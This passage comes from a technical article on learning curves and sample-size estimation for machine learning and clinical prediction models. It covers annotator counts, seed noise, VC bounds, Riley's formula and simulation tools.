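| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Reaching 90% of the improvement would take about 10 annotators per item for KL divergence and between 20 and 50 for entropy correlation. KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few annotators can estimate well. Entropy correlation also depends on the shares of the less popular answers, so it needs more annotators. A second test, on whether conversations are safe, showed a similar gap. Three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% in entropy correlation. That test differs from the first in several ways, so Kohli calls it exploratory.

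The network trained on the shares had a plain accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 76.9% for the one trained on majority answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

These experiments don't show whether to buy more labels per item or more items, because Kohli kept the items fixed. The 2,179 training items received 100 labels each, 217,900 in total, and the same budget could have put one label on each of 217,900 items. The choice also depends on what is scarce. In the Kinyarwanda project, a skilled person needs several minutes to write a new sentence, so a second label on an existing one could cost less.

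### New places for robots

Robot imitation learning is a clear example of how adding one kind of data can stop helping while adding another kind still does. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) studied robot arms that learned to pour water into a mug and to put a computer mouse on its pad. People recorded about 120 demonstrations of each task in each of 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in every place. The researchers trained models on subsets of the places and demonstrations, then tested each model in eight new places with new objects.

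The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of places, but followed no clear power law in the number of demonstrations. The score levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32, or about 50 per place. A team working in 8 places would therefore see a plateau after 400 demonstrations and might conclude that the robot had learned all it could, although demonstrations in new places would still help. Extra objects in the same place helped when there were few places but made almost no difference with 16.

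The researchers then tried 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robots succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of trials in unfamiliar places. This is good evidence for the recipe on simple tasks, though harder ones may need more than 50 demonstrations per place. The power law is less certain. The researchers fitted it to six points, which were too few to estimate an asymptote, so they left it out. They predicted from this fit that the mouse task would need 1,191 places for a score of 0.99, but did not test the prediction.

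*EgoVerse* (2026) found a similar pattern in head-mounted camera videos of people folding clothes. Beyond a moderate amount of data, more video from the same scenes helped less and less, while video from new scenes still improved predictions in scenes the model had not seen. But this experiment measured only how well a model predicted recorded hand movements, and the 2024 robot study found that such prediction errors often do not track how well a robot performs.

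A project that expects new objects should not count scenes as its examples. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on more scenes with a single object raised the success rate in unseen scenes by 36.5 points with one method and 31 with another. On unseen objects, both methods fell below the starting model, and only the first recovered as the number of scenes grew. Training on more objects transferred better, although the first method needed eight objects to outperform the starting model.

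New places are harder to add than new demonstrations. In *HubEgo-100K* (2026), Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues note that one well-known robot data set took 50 people a year to record in 564 scenes. Their company instead had 12,227 people film their own work in 15,548 settings, with phones on their heads. To check whether the variety was running out, the team put the recordings in random order and found that the last 10% of the hours still added 356 new people and about 84 new nouns to the descriptions. Any project can make such a count before training a model, but a new noun is not proof that a robot would learn anything useful, and this first release of the data did not include a test of that.

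### Rare classes inside an average

Even when the examples are independent, a single score can hide which of them still help. Suppose 99% of a support desk's messages are of one common type and the rest are of one rare type. Suppose also that accuracy on each type follows the example curve, where n counts only the examples of that type. The table shows what happens when the desk increases its number of randomly chosen, labeled messages from 10,000 to 100,000.

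| | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common type | 88.0% | 89.2% | 1.2 points |
| Rare type | 77.3% | 85.0% | 7.6 points |
| All messages | 87.9% | 89.2% | 1.3 points |

The rare type starts with only 100 examples, so it is still on the steep part of its own learning curve. Its gain of 7.6 points adds less than a tenth of a point to overall accuracy. If the test set has 1,000 messages, the whole rise in overall accuracy is smaller than the margin of error, and the desk would see a plateau. An average that weights both types equally would rise by 4.4 points.

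*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes how common classes in image recognition supply more images and therefore more of the updates to the model's weights. Researchers in this field usually report separate scores for classes with many, a medium number and few training images.

Some medical researchers change the horizontal axis instead. *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (2024) plots performance against the number of patients in the training data who developed the disease. It cites earlier work on clinical prediction in which this number tracked the performance of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, more closely than the total number of patients did. On this axis, conventional models levelled off with less data than deep networks, and all the methods seemed to converge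 with enough data. The deep networks might have done better at small sizes if the researchers had tuned their settings at each size, rather than once on the full training set.

Looking only at the class that matters most can mislead as well. The Kinyarwanda project accepted any model that found at least 95% of critical messages. One model found 97.5% of them by calling nearly every urgent message critical, and it recognised less than 1% of the urgent ones. The test set had only nine sentences, so these figures are weak evidence about the model, but they illustrate the flaw in the rule.

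Scoring each class separately requires enough test items in each one. A random test set of 1,000 messages contains only about ten of a type that makes up 1% of messages, so a single mistake changes that type's accuracy by about ten points. Labelling random messages is also an inefficient way to improve accuracy on a rare type. Going from 100 rare examples to 1,000 takes about 90,000 more random labels, of which about 89,100 go to the common type. Active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples that people label, is meant to avoid some of this waste.

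## What one training run at a fixed size shows

Many teams set a labelling budget, spend all of it, train one model and measure its score. Suppose one such team buys 1,000 labelled examples and its model gets 80% of a test set right. The team now has an estimate of one point on its learning curve, V(1,000) = 0.80, and wants to know whether another 9,000 labels would be worth the money.

### One score, at least three unknowns

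The power law V(n) = a − b·n^(−g) has three unknowns, and one score supplies only one equation. Pick any asymptote a above 0.80 and any positive exponent g, set b = (a − 0.80)·1000^g, and the curve passes exactly through the measured score. Two of the infinitely many solutions are

0.82 − 20/n and 0.95 − 1.19·n^(−0.3).

| n | 0.82 − 20/n | 0.95 − 1.19·n^(−0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72.0% | 70.7% |
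| 1,000 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 4,000 | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| 10,000 | 81.8% | 87.5% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 95% |

The measured score fits both curves equally well. If the curve with the 82% asymptote is the true one, the next 9,000 labels add 1.8 points, and no number of labels will reach 85%. If the other curve is true, the same 9,000 labels add 7.5 points, and about 3,850 labels in total are enough to reach 85%.

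A second run on 200 of the examples would probably not show which curve is right. The curves differ by 1.3 points at that size, which is less than the 1.4-point standard error of an accuracy near 72% on a 1,000-item test. The power law is also the simple case, since a curve with a peak or a sudden jump needs more than three numbers to describe it.

A model can reach the same accuracy on two tasks but need far more examples for one than for the other. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 examples each. Its best accuracy was 95% both at spotting drug side effects in medical text and at keeping track of objects that people swap. Je and Raffel also computed the share of the possible improvement that the model had achieved, averaged over all training set sizes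 on a logarithmic scale. This average was 66% for side effects and 26% for swapped objects, so the model learned to spot side effects from far fewer examples. A team that saw only the 95% could not tell whether it had bought many more labels than it needed.

### Noise in the score

The measured 80% is not exactly V(1,000) either, because it depends on which examples landed in the training and test sets and on the random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

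The effect of the test set is the easiest to calculate. If a model's true accuracy is V and the test has m independent items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(V·(1 − V)/m).

For V = 0.80 and m = 1,000, the standard error is 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.5 points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many test items.

The choice of training examples matters most when the set is small. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) splits the variance of the error between training runs into a constant part, due to the seed, and a part due to the choice of examples, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the set. Averages over many image networks supported this. Je and Raffel's repeat runs are also consistent with it. When they changed the seed, which also changed the training examples, accuracy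 on a typical task moved by 2.8 points at 50 examples and by about one point at 5,000.

*Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the spread between runs of a tiny language model also shrank quickly as the training subsets grew, and concludes that one fixed seed is enough at moderate and large sizes. Some fine-tuning results contradict that as a general rule. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, three times on the same tens of thousands of examples, changing only the seed. The scores on a 1,000-item test were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. In the second run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line the test required, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so the model had partly failed to learn the answer format.

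That spread of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured from single runs. They calculated that reliably detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each version, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. These figures are rough because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs, which was 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

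The same project cut its reasoning examples from 62,562 to 15,607, and the score stayed at 69.5. If identical runs can differ by 7.7 points, these two equal scores are weak evidence that a plateau began before 15,607 examples.

Results from smaller models can vary even more between runs. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports fine-tuning RoBERTa, an older language model, with ten different seeds on one fixed split of the data. Mean accuracy was 69.7%, with a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points. On another data set, one of the ten runs identified no positive examples.

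Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the sources of noise on five tasks, including image classification and sentiment analysis. They varied one source at a time and trained 200 models for each. Resampling the data, which changed both the training and the test examples, caused the most variance. Changing the starting weights or the order of the examples generally caused less than half as much. On the three classification tasks, the spread from resampling was close to what the test-set formula above predicts, which suggests that the limited number of test items caused most of it. The total noise was about as large as the typical published improvement over the previous best result.

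Bouthillier and colleagues recommend changing as many of these sources as possible between repeats. Repeats that change only the seed all use the same data split, so their average can be precise but still wrong if that split is unrepresentative.

### A trained model and a training procedure

After a single training run, a team can judge whether the model is good enough to use by testing it on 1,000 held-out items, which measures its accuracy to within a few percentage points. The team does not need to know whether another run would have produced a better or worse model, because it will use only this one.

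One run estimates R(A(S_n)), the loss of one trained model, whereas the learning curve plots R̄(n), the average of this loss over runs at size n. A team needs R̄(n) to claim that its method reaches 80% with 1,000 labels, or to predict what a colleague with a different set of 1,000 labels will get.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, proved how hard it is to establish anything about R̄(n) without assumptions. They consider a team with N labelled examples that wants to certify that R̄(n) is below some target error τ. The team may run the training procedure as often as it likes, on real or invented data, but may not reason from its code. The test has to be safe for every possible procedure and data source, which means that it wrongly certifies a bad procedure with probability at most α. The examples are independent, the loss has an upper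 limit, and there are infinitely many possible examples. Under these conditions, and for large N, the chance that the test certifies a procedure that really is good enough is at most about

α·(1 + (τ − R̄(n)) / (R_max − τ))^(N/n),

where R_max is the highest error that any model could have on this data.

For a procedure with a true error of 20%, a target of 25%, α = 5% and R_max = 100%, the term in brackets is 1.067. If N is about equal to n, the chance of certifying the procedure is at most 5.3%, hardly better than the 5% that guessing would give. If N is ten times n, the chance is at most 9.5%. An 80% chance requires N to be at least 43 times n, so certifying a claim about training on 1,000 examples would take at least 43,000 labels.

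Even a perfect procedure is hard to certify. If two classes are equally common and N = n + 1, the team has at most about a 10% chance of showing even that the procedure beats a coin toss. For losses without an upper limit, such as squared error, no amount of data helps.

Suppose a training procedure works well unless the training set contains one particular kind of example, which ruins the model. If one example in n is of this kind, a training set of size n contains at least one with probability 63%, so the procedure usually fails. But a team with only n + 1 examples has a 37% chance of having none, and then every run it tries will look fine. Inventing examples doesn't help, because the team would have to guess the harmful kind among infinitely many.

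A procedure is stable if its model changes little when one training example is removed. Luo and Barber show that the same limit holds for stable procedures, except those so stable that every training set of size n gives a model with nearly the same error. For those, one model's test score is already a good estimate of R̄(n). Comparing two procedures is equally hard.

These results rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible procedure, which no one needs in order to use logistic regression. A team that retrains a familiar method on several subsets and gets similar scores has good reason to trust the average. But it is assuming that the method has no hidden way to fail, and the Greek fine-tuning run that lost its answer format shows that this assumption can be false for large networks.

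### Comparing two methods at one size

Teams often compare methods on a data set of one size, which can also mislead. Hoiem and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, to sort small photos into 100 categories. One started from random weights. The other was already trained on ImageNet, and only its last layer was trained on the new photos. The table shows the error rates from the curves they fitted.

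| Photos per category | From random weights | Pretrained, last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.0% | 45.6% |
| 100 | 44.9% | 37.4% |
| 400 | 27.9% | 32.4% |
| 1,600 (extrapolated) | 18.3% | 29.3% |

With 400 photos per category, the network that started from random weights is 4.5 points better, but with 100 it is 7.5 points worse. The curves cross at about 215 photos per category, so the ranking at 400 would be wrong for a project that can get only 100.

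Hoiem and colleagues therefore proposed reporting two numbers for each method. One is the error at the full size N. The other, which they call data reliance, measures how strongly the error depends on the amount of data. On a power law it equals

2g·b·N^(−g),

or twice the exponent times the excess error. Using a quarter of the data raises the error by roughly the data reliance, and using four times the data lowers it by roughly half of it. The data reliance is 18.2 points for the network that started from random weights and 5.6 for the pretrained one. That is enough to predict both the crossing and the growing gap at larger sizes, but a single run cannot supply it, because it depends on the slope of the curve.

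A learning curve can also show how many extra labeled examples a design choice is worth. In another of their experiments, randomly cropping and flipping the training photos reduced the error about as much as having 1.8 times as many photos. A comparison at one size would have shown only that it helped.

### An inbox with 135 test emails

A small annotation project from autumn 2026 shows how these problems combine. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) wanted to know whether fine-tuning a language model would beat a simple baseline, logistic regression on the words and letter sequences in each email. The owner of one inbox had labelled 722 emails. Lucca set aside 135 of them for testing and drew nested subsets of 50 to 587 labels from the rest. The two language models had 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. Before any fine-tuning, Lucca registered five hypotheses with numerical thresholds,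 so that the results could not influence what counted as success.

The table shows the accuracy at recognising the type of message, averaged over two seeds.

| Labels | Baseline | 0.8 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68.1% | 49.3% | |
| 100 | 70.4% | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 70.4% | |
| 300 | 73.3% | 77.8% | |
| 400 | 75.2% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| 587 | 73.3% | 74.1% | 76.7% |

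The smaller language model trails the baseline by 3.0 points at 100 labels, leads by 4.5 at 300 and by only 0.7 at 587. A team with 100 labels would have kept the baseline, one with 300 would have switched to the language model, and one with 587 would have called it a tie.

The test set has only 135 emails, too few to tell whether any of these conclusions is right. A single email changes a system's accuracy by 0.74 points. The 95% interval for the baseline's accuracy with all labels runs from 65.3% to 80.1%, and every score in the table from 100 labels upward falls inside it. The gap between two systems is less uncertain than that because they are tested on the same emails. But if there are 30 emails that only one of the two systems gets right, the standard error of the gap is still about four points, nearly as large as the biggest lead at any size from 100 labels upward.

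The same goes for the shape of the curve. Lucca predicted that the fine-tuned curve would gain less than one point per 100 labels somewhere between 300 and 400 labels, and the smaller model's curve did, gaining 0.7 points, or one email. It then fell by 4.4 points, about six emails. The drop could be noise, or the curve could be truly ill-behaved. Lucca's main hypothesis, that the larger model would lead by at least three points at every size from 300 labels up, failed because the lead at 400 was 2.6 points, a shortfall of less than one email.

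The ranking of the two models depends on the score used. With all 587 labels, the larger model was clearly ahead on a score that weights every message type equally (0.581 against 0.406), because the baseline never recognised the two rarest types. On three yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an email needs a reply, the baseline had the higher average accuracy at every training set size.

At an accuracy of 73%, narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 840 test emails, more than the owner had labelled in total. The labels also came from one person reviewing a model's suggestions, so they may be biased towards those suggestions. The study is therefore a poor guide to how many labels an email classifier needs, but it shows that you can learn little about the curve from a few hundred labels when they have to be split between training and testing.

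### Recovering the curve from subsets

A team that has spent its whole budget can still do what Lucca did and train on parts of the data it already has, which requires no new labels. Hoiem and colleagues suggest that models trained on the full set, a half, a quarter and an eighth may be enough for a routine evaluation. If training time is proportional to n, the three extra runs together take seven eighths as long as the full run. Their own more careful design trained 31 models, one on the full set, two on halves, four on quarters and so on, which takes as long as five full runs.

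Training on subsets of the data answers much of the objection to a fixed budget. Subsets can show that the last half of the labels added almost nothing, that the score was still climbing steeply at the end, or that another method would have been better with less data. To check how well four noisy points determine a curve, Hoiem and colleagues drew such points 100 times and fitted a curve to each draw. The error at the full size and the data reliance were about the same each time.

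The asymptote varied widely between fits, and for two of the networks in the main experiments the best-fitting asymptote was a negative error rate, which is impossible. The two curves that both score 80% at 1,000 labels show why.

| n | 0.82 − 20/n | 0.95 − 1.19·n^(−0.3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 66.0% | 67.0% | −1.0 points |
| 250 | 74.0% | 72.3% | 1.7 points |
| 500 | 78.0% | 76.6% | 1.4 points |
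| 1,000 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0 |

At these four sizes, the differences between the curves are about as large as the noise, though exact scores would easily distinguish them. In Je and Raffel's repeat runs, a new seed typically changed accuracy by two to three points at 200 and 500 examples. Scoring all four models on the same test items helps, because an unusually easy test then raises the whole curve without changing its shape much, but it doesn't reduce noise from the training runs. Averaging many runs at each size would reduce that noise but take more computation. At 10,000 labels, which is beyond the budget, the two curves are 5.7 points apart.

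Training on subsets also cannot reveal a jump that comes only at larger sizes. Performance on some of Je and Raffel's tasks barely improved over the first few sizes and then improved sharply. Predicting the curve above the budget requires a formula and the assumption that it still holds there.

The information also comes late. Je and Raffel point out that labelling a large pool to measure the curve defeats the purpose of estimating how many labels a task needs. A team that learns from the subsets that 300 labels would have been enough has already paid for 1,000.

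## Setting the size before any data are labelled

The size of the test set can be calculated before labelling begins. The standard error of a measured accuracy is largest when the true accuracy is 50%, so a test set of 1,068 independent items gives a margin of error of at most three percentage points either way at 95% confidence, whatever the model's accuracy. Pollsters size their surveys with the same calculation, and medical researchers work out how many patients a drug trial needs before recruiting any.

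A training set is harder to size this way, because n* depends on the asymptote, the scale and the exponent of a learning curve that nobody has measured yet. Researchers have tried both preparing for the worst case and borrowing plausible values from earlier studies.

### A guarantee for every data source

The worst-case approach goes back to a theorem that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1971. The theorem applies to a fixed set of candidate classifiers, such as all linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and predict one class if the total exceeds a cut-off. The VC dimension, D, measures the flexibility of the set. It is the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with d inputs, D = d + 1.

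In a common textbook form of the theorem, a team trains on n independent examples. The probability that any candidate's training error lies more than ε from its true error is then at most

4·(2en/D)^D · exp(−ε²n/8),

where e is 2.718. The middle factor grows as a power of n and the last one shrinks exponentially, so a large enough n makes the bound as small as anyone wants. No property of the data appears in the expression, which means that a team can solve it for n before seeing a single example.

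Linear classifiers with ten inputs have a VC dimension D of 11. For ε = 5 points and a 5% risk of failure, the required number of labels n is about 447,000. With that many labels, a team could pick the linear classifier with the fewest training mistakes and be 95% sure that its true error was within ten points of the best linear classifier's. With 100 inputs, the same guarantee requires about four million labels.

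In practice, the training set can be far smaller than the worst-case number. Olaniran, Shamsutdinova and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation*, trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on simulated patients with ten inputs, 20% of whom had the condition to be predicted. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk than a random patient without it. With 154 training patients, at least 80% of training sets gave a model within 0.05 of the best possible AUC. Meeting a stricter requirement on the predicted probabilities required 1,311 patients. The worst-case number is about 340 times the larger figure, though the comparison is rough because these measures differ from the error rate.

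The bound is so high partly because it must hold for the least favourable data source and for every candidate at once. Later proofs removed the logarithmic factor but showed that, for some sources, the number of examples must still grow in proportion to D/ε². Such bounds become impractical for large networks. The counting argument described earlier required more than 80 billion examples for a network with 395 million weights.

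The guarantee also only compares the chosen classifier with the best one in the set, which may itself be wrong 40% of the time. A team that needs 85% accuracy can't tell from the bound whether any linear classifier can reach it. A richer set might contain a better classifier, but it has a larger D. If the set contains every possible classifier, D is infinite and learning can be arbitrarily slow.

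### A formula from medicine

Clinical researchers who build models to predict a patient's risk of some outcome borrow values instead. These models are often regressions with a few dozen coefficients, and the study protocols commonly include a calculated sample size. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018), in the symposium collection *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, proposed a formula to replace rules of thumb. Their stated aim was to find the necessary size before data collection.

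Riley and colleagues choose a sample size that limits overfitting. A regression trained on too few patients partly fits noise, so its predictions for new patients are too extreme. Statisticians can correct this by multiplying all the coefficients by a shrinkage factor S below 1. An S of 0.9 means the fitted effects were about a tenth too strong, which is the most overfitting Riley and colleagues accept.

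The formula for n builds on an older estimate by van Houwelingen and Le Cessie,

S = 1 − p/LR,

where p is the number of coefficients, not counting the intercept. LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, which measures how much better the fitted model explains the training outcomes than a model with no predictors. It is linked to the Cox–Snell R², a measure of fit, by LR = −n·ln(1 − R²). The R² on the training data is too optimistic, so the formula uses R²/S there, where R² now stands for the value to expect in new patients. Substituting this and solving for n gives

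n = p / ((S − 1)·ln(1 − R²/S)).

Two further conditions usually matter less. The first limits the optimism in the fit to 0.05, on a scale where a perfect model scores 1. The formula is the same, with S replaced by R²/(R² + 0.05·R²_max), where R²_max = 1 − (φ^φ·(1 − φ)^(1−φ))² is the highest possible R² when a share φ of patients have the outcome. The second requires the study to estimate φ to within five percentage points, which takes (1.96/0.05)²·φ·(1 − φ) patients. The minimum sample size is the largest of the three numbers.

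*CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), a protocol for a study of prostate cancer detection from MRI scans, gives an example. Its researchers expect 34% of patients to have significant cancer, count at least 20 coefficients, and assume an R² of 0.15. The overfitting condition gives 20/(0.1 × 0.1823), or 1,097 patients. The limit on optimism requires 501, and the estimate of φ requires 345. The protocol sets the minimum at about 1,200.

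### The guess inside the formula

R² is the hardest input to know in advance because it describes how well a model that has not been built yet will predict. The table shows the prostate calculation with other guesses for R².

| Expected R² | Minimum number of patients |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,500 |
| 0.10 | 1,699 |
| 0.15 | 1,097 |
| 0.20 | 796 |
| 0.30 | 494 |

A weaker model needs more patients because more of what it fits is noise, so a team that overestimates how well its predictors work will collect too little data. The required size also depends on the guess for φ. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), researchers planning a model of catheter-related bloodstream infections calculated a minimum of 7,027 catheter episodes if 3.14% led to an infection, and 16,621 if 1.31% did. Even p can be uncertain. For models with strong built-in prior knowledge,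 *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) replaces p with an effective number of coefficients, which researchers can compute only from a fitted model.

Sometimes nobody has published a usable R². The protocol for *The development and validation of a prognostic model to PREDICT Relapse*, a study of depression, found no earlier model of relapse with a reported R², so it used a recommended default of 15% of the highest possible value, which came to 0.0945.

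This default has some support from simulations in *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, where the minimum sample size for models with ten predictors was 898 patients at φ = 20% and 749 at φ = 50%. When all ten predictors were truly related to the outcome, the models' R² on new patients was higher than the default in all 500 repetitions, so the default was cautious. The opposite happened when the researchers entered the R² of the whole simulated population, which models trained on limited samples tend not to reach. A default can also be too high if the predictors are nearly useless.

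Riley has since tested the formula in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* (Pate, Martin and Riley, 2026). The study simulated thousands of combinations of predictors, effects and sample sizes, and compared van Houwelingen and Le Cessie's S with the factor that worked best on a million new patients. S was too high for models with a high AUC, which makes the formula's sample too small, and too low for models with a low AUC. The errors shrank as samples grew. When the sample size came from the formula, the true shrinkage factor missed the target of 0.9 by 0.041 on average, compared with 0.004 when it came from simulation. Pate and colleagues now often prefer simulation. Still, an average miss of 0.04 is small next to the sevenfold range in the table above, so the inputs are the larger risk.

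There are good reasons to use the criteria. They were designed to prevent overfitting, and the only prediction of accuracy they require is one cautious value of R². The usual alternative is no calculation at all, as the title of one systematic review suggests: *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*. But meeting the criteria only keeps a model from being badly overconfident. A model with an R² of 0.05 and 3,500 patients meets them but may still be too weak to help any doctor.

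Several studies calculated the minimum sample size after they had the data. The prostate project already had more than 7,000 patients and the catheter project 30,862 episodes. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, which predicted coronary artery disease, calculated a minimum of 1,756 participants for 32 coefficients and had 2,067. A minimum is enough for checking an existing data set, but someone who has to pay for each label also needs to know when to stop labelling.

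Another formula in the same tradition aims at performance directly. It sets a limit m on the average gap between a patient's predicted and true probability. *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) used it to size a study of surgical patients. With the terms rearranged, it reads

m = 0.60·φ^0.259·p^0.504·n^(−0.544).

For φ = 0.5, p = 74 and m = 0.05, the formula gives an n of about 3,750 patients. It is a power-law learning curve with an asymptote of zero error and an exponent of 0.544, which researchers fitted to simulated data. Halving m requires about 3.6 times as many patients. Anyone who uses the formula assumes that this exponent also holds for their own data, where nobody has measured it.

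### Simulated patients

Simulation tools replace the formula with an explicit learning curve. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the free software package pmsims. The user enters the number of predictors, the share of patients with the outcome, the performance the model would reach with a very large sample, and the acceptable shortfall from that performance. The program then adjusts an artificial population until a model trained on a large sample of it reaches the stated performance.

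To find the required size, the method next draws training sets from the population, fits a model to each and tests the models on a separate large sample. Starting from a rough guess, it doubles or halves the training-set size n until one size falls short of the target and another meets it. It then fits a smooth curve to the scores between those two sizes and uses the curve to choose which size to try next. The user can ask for the smallest n at which the average model meets the target, or the smallest n at which 80% of training sets produce a model that meets it. The second option, called assurance, protects a team against an unlucky sample.

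Olaniran and colleagues ran the program for logistic regression with a large-sample AUC of 0.80. The table gives the number of patients needed for 80% assurance. The calibration slope in the last column is the shrinkage factor a model turns out to need, so this criterion again limits overfitting.

| Predictors | Patients with the outcome | AUC of at least 0.75 | Calibration slope of at least 0.9 |
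|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 154 | 1,311 |
| 10 | 5% | 431 | 3,515 |
| 100 | 20% | 1,307 | 8,654 |
| 100 | 5% | 3,691 | 23,955 |

All eight numbers belong to the same kind of model with the same asymptote, and the largest is more than 150 times the smallest.

Olaniran and colleagues trained models at the recommended sizes and tested them on 30,000 new simulated patients. Average performance came within 1% of the target. Models trained at the sizes given by pmsampsize, the standard program for the criteria of Riley and colleagues, missed it by up to 9.84% when the AUC was high. This is good evidence that the search works, but the test patients came from the kind of population that the program had assumed, with normally distributed predictors that all had the same effect. A hospital's real patients may be different. The user must also guess the large-sample AUC, which is the asymptote of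 the learning curve, before the program can work out the rest of the curve. The search also assumes that performance never falls as n grows, and Olaniran and colleagues advise users to set the search range by hand if it might.

Sample-size methods can give very different answers for the same project. Shamsutdinova and colleagues considered a model with ten predictors, an outcome in 6.3% of patients and an AUC of 0.82. The recommended size for logistic regression ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients, partly because the methods had different targets. But even when two simulation programs used the same target, a calibration slope of 0.9 with assurance, pmsims recommended 3,510 patients and samplesizedev recommended 940. Flexible models such as random forests and neural networks needed five to ten times as many patients on average. For two other projects, the recommendations for logistic regression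 ranged from 1,000 to 15,000, and some exceeded 20,000 when the model did not match the true relationship.

### Neural networks

The number of coefficients in a neural network is a poor guide to its flexibility. Phan-Trong, Gupta and Venkatesh (2026), in *A Statistical Approach to Estimate Sample Size of Machine Learning Models*, propose a way around this problem. A team trains its model on pilot data, then trains a second network to copy the model's predictions. The second network uses ReLU units, which output zero up to a threshold and rise linearly above it, so its predictions are exactly linear within each of many regions of the input space.

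The method treats each region as a small linear regression. It calculates how strong the relationship is there and how many examples are needed to detect it with 80% probability. It then finds the smallest total n at which regions making up a chosen share of the space, such as 90%, have enough examples. It leaves out regions where the relationship is too weak to matter, using a threshold the user sets.

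The choice of R² threshold can change the required size more than anything else. On one artificial problem with two inputs, the required size for a support vector machine was 22,598 when the user kept regions with an R² of at least 0.02, 2,855 with a threshold of 0.13, and 1,335 with a threshold of 0.26. The required size also depends on the model. For a data set of 1,030 samples on the strength of concrete, the method recommended 6,206 examples for a neural network and 12,412 for a support vector machine.

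For a data set of 345 patients with liver disorders, the recommended sample sizes ranged from about 20,600 to 42,600. The method took its regions from a model trained on those 345 patients, so if the model had fitted noise, the recommended size would depend on that noise. The method also aims to detect a relationship in every region, not to reach a given accuracy, so a team that wants 85% accuracy would still have to measure it. Because the method starts from a trained model, it cannot set a size before any labels exist.

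### Ten events per variable, a thousand examples

Rules of thumb need fewer inputs than any formula. The best known in medicine, which Peduzzi and colleagues studied in 1996, is ten events per predictor, where an event is a patient who has the outcome. The prostate project has 20 predictors, so it would need 200 events. With 34% of patients affected, that means about 590 patients, roughly half the number given by the criteria of Riley and colleagues. Shamsutdinova and colleagues list studies that recommend 20 events per predictor, and others that found five enough when the predictors were weakly correlated and the model penalized large coefficients. The rule can't account for this range because it doesn't include how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome.

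A common figure for fine-tuning language models is about a thousand examples. It owes much to *LIMA*, a 2023 paper in which Zhou and others fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers and got high-quality responses. *LIMA* tested general instruction following, where the model mostly had to learn a style of answering, and did not measure how many examples are needed to classify legal documents or medical notes.

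Other projects report plateaus at much smaller sizes. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that imitates human ratings of text and code. A language model proposes grading criteria, and a regression picks a few and weights them to match the ratings. On three data sets, with training sizes from 5 to 640, the system's agreement with people levelled off at about 80 labelled examples.

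The system uses labels only to select and weight the language model's criteria, and a regression with about five inputs soon stops improving with more data. The plateau was not high. With one of the language models, Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.32, 0.34 and 0.15 on the three data sets. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might keep improving with more labels.

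Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SFT-TA*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 100, 200, 300, 600 and 900 examples to identify themes in interviews with parents of children who have a heart condition. An AI judge preferred the fine-tuned model's themes more often as the training set grew to about 300 examples, where the preference rate plateaued, with only small gains after that. The researchers had chosen this scale because an earlier study of several language models had reported saturation at 200 to 300 examples.

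But the training examples came from only ten themes written by people, which language models had reworded many times. Like the Kinyarwanda sentences, these rewordings soon stop adding information, and the curve does not show how much an eleventh theme would help. The test was also too small to detect a gain of a few points between 300 and 900 training examples. By Yi and colleagues' own calculation, its 100 comparisons were enough to detect a preference about 20 points above chance.

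So neither plateau supports a general rule. The grammar classifier for conversations between children and caregivers, mentioned earlier, levelled off at about 2,000 examples. The projects also all differed in their models, scores and kinds of label.

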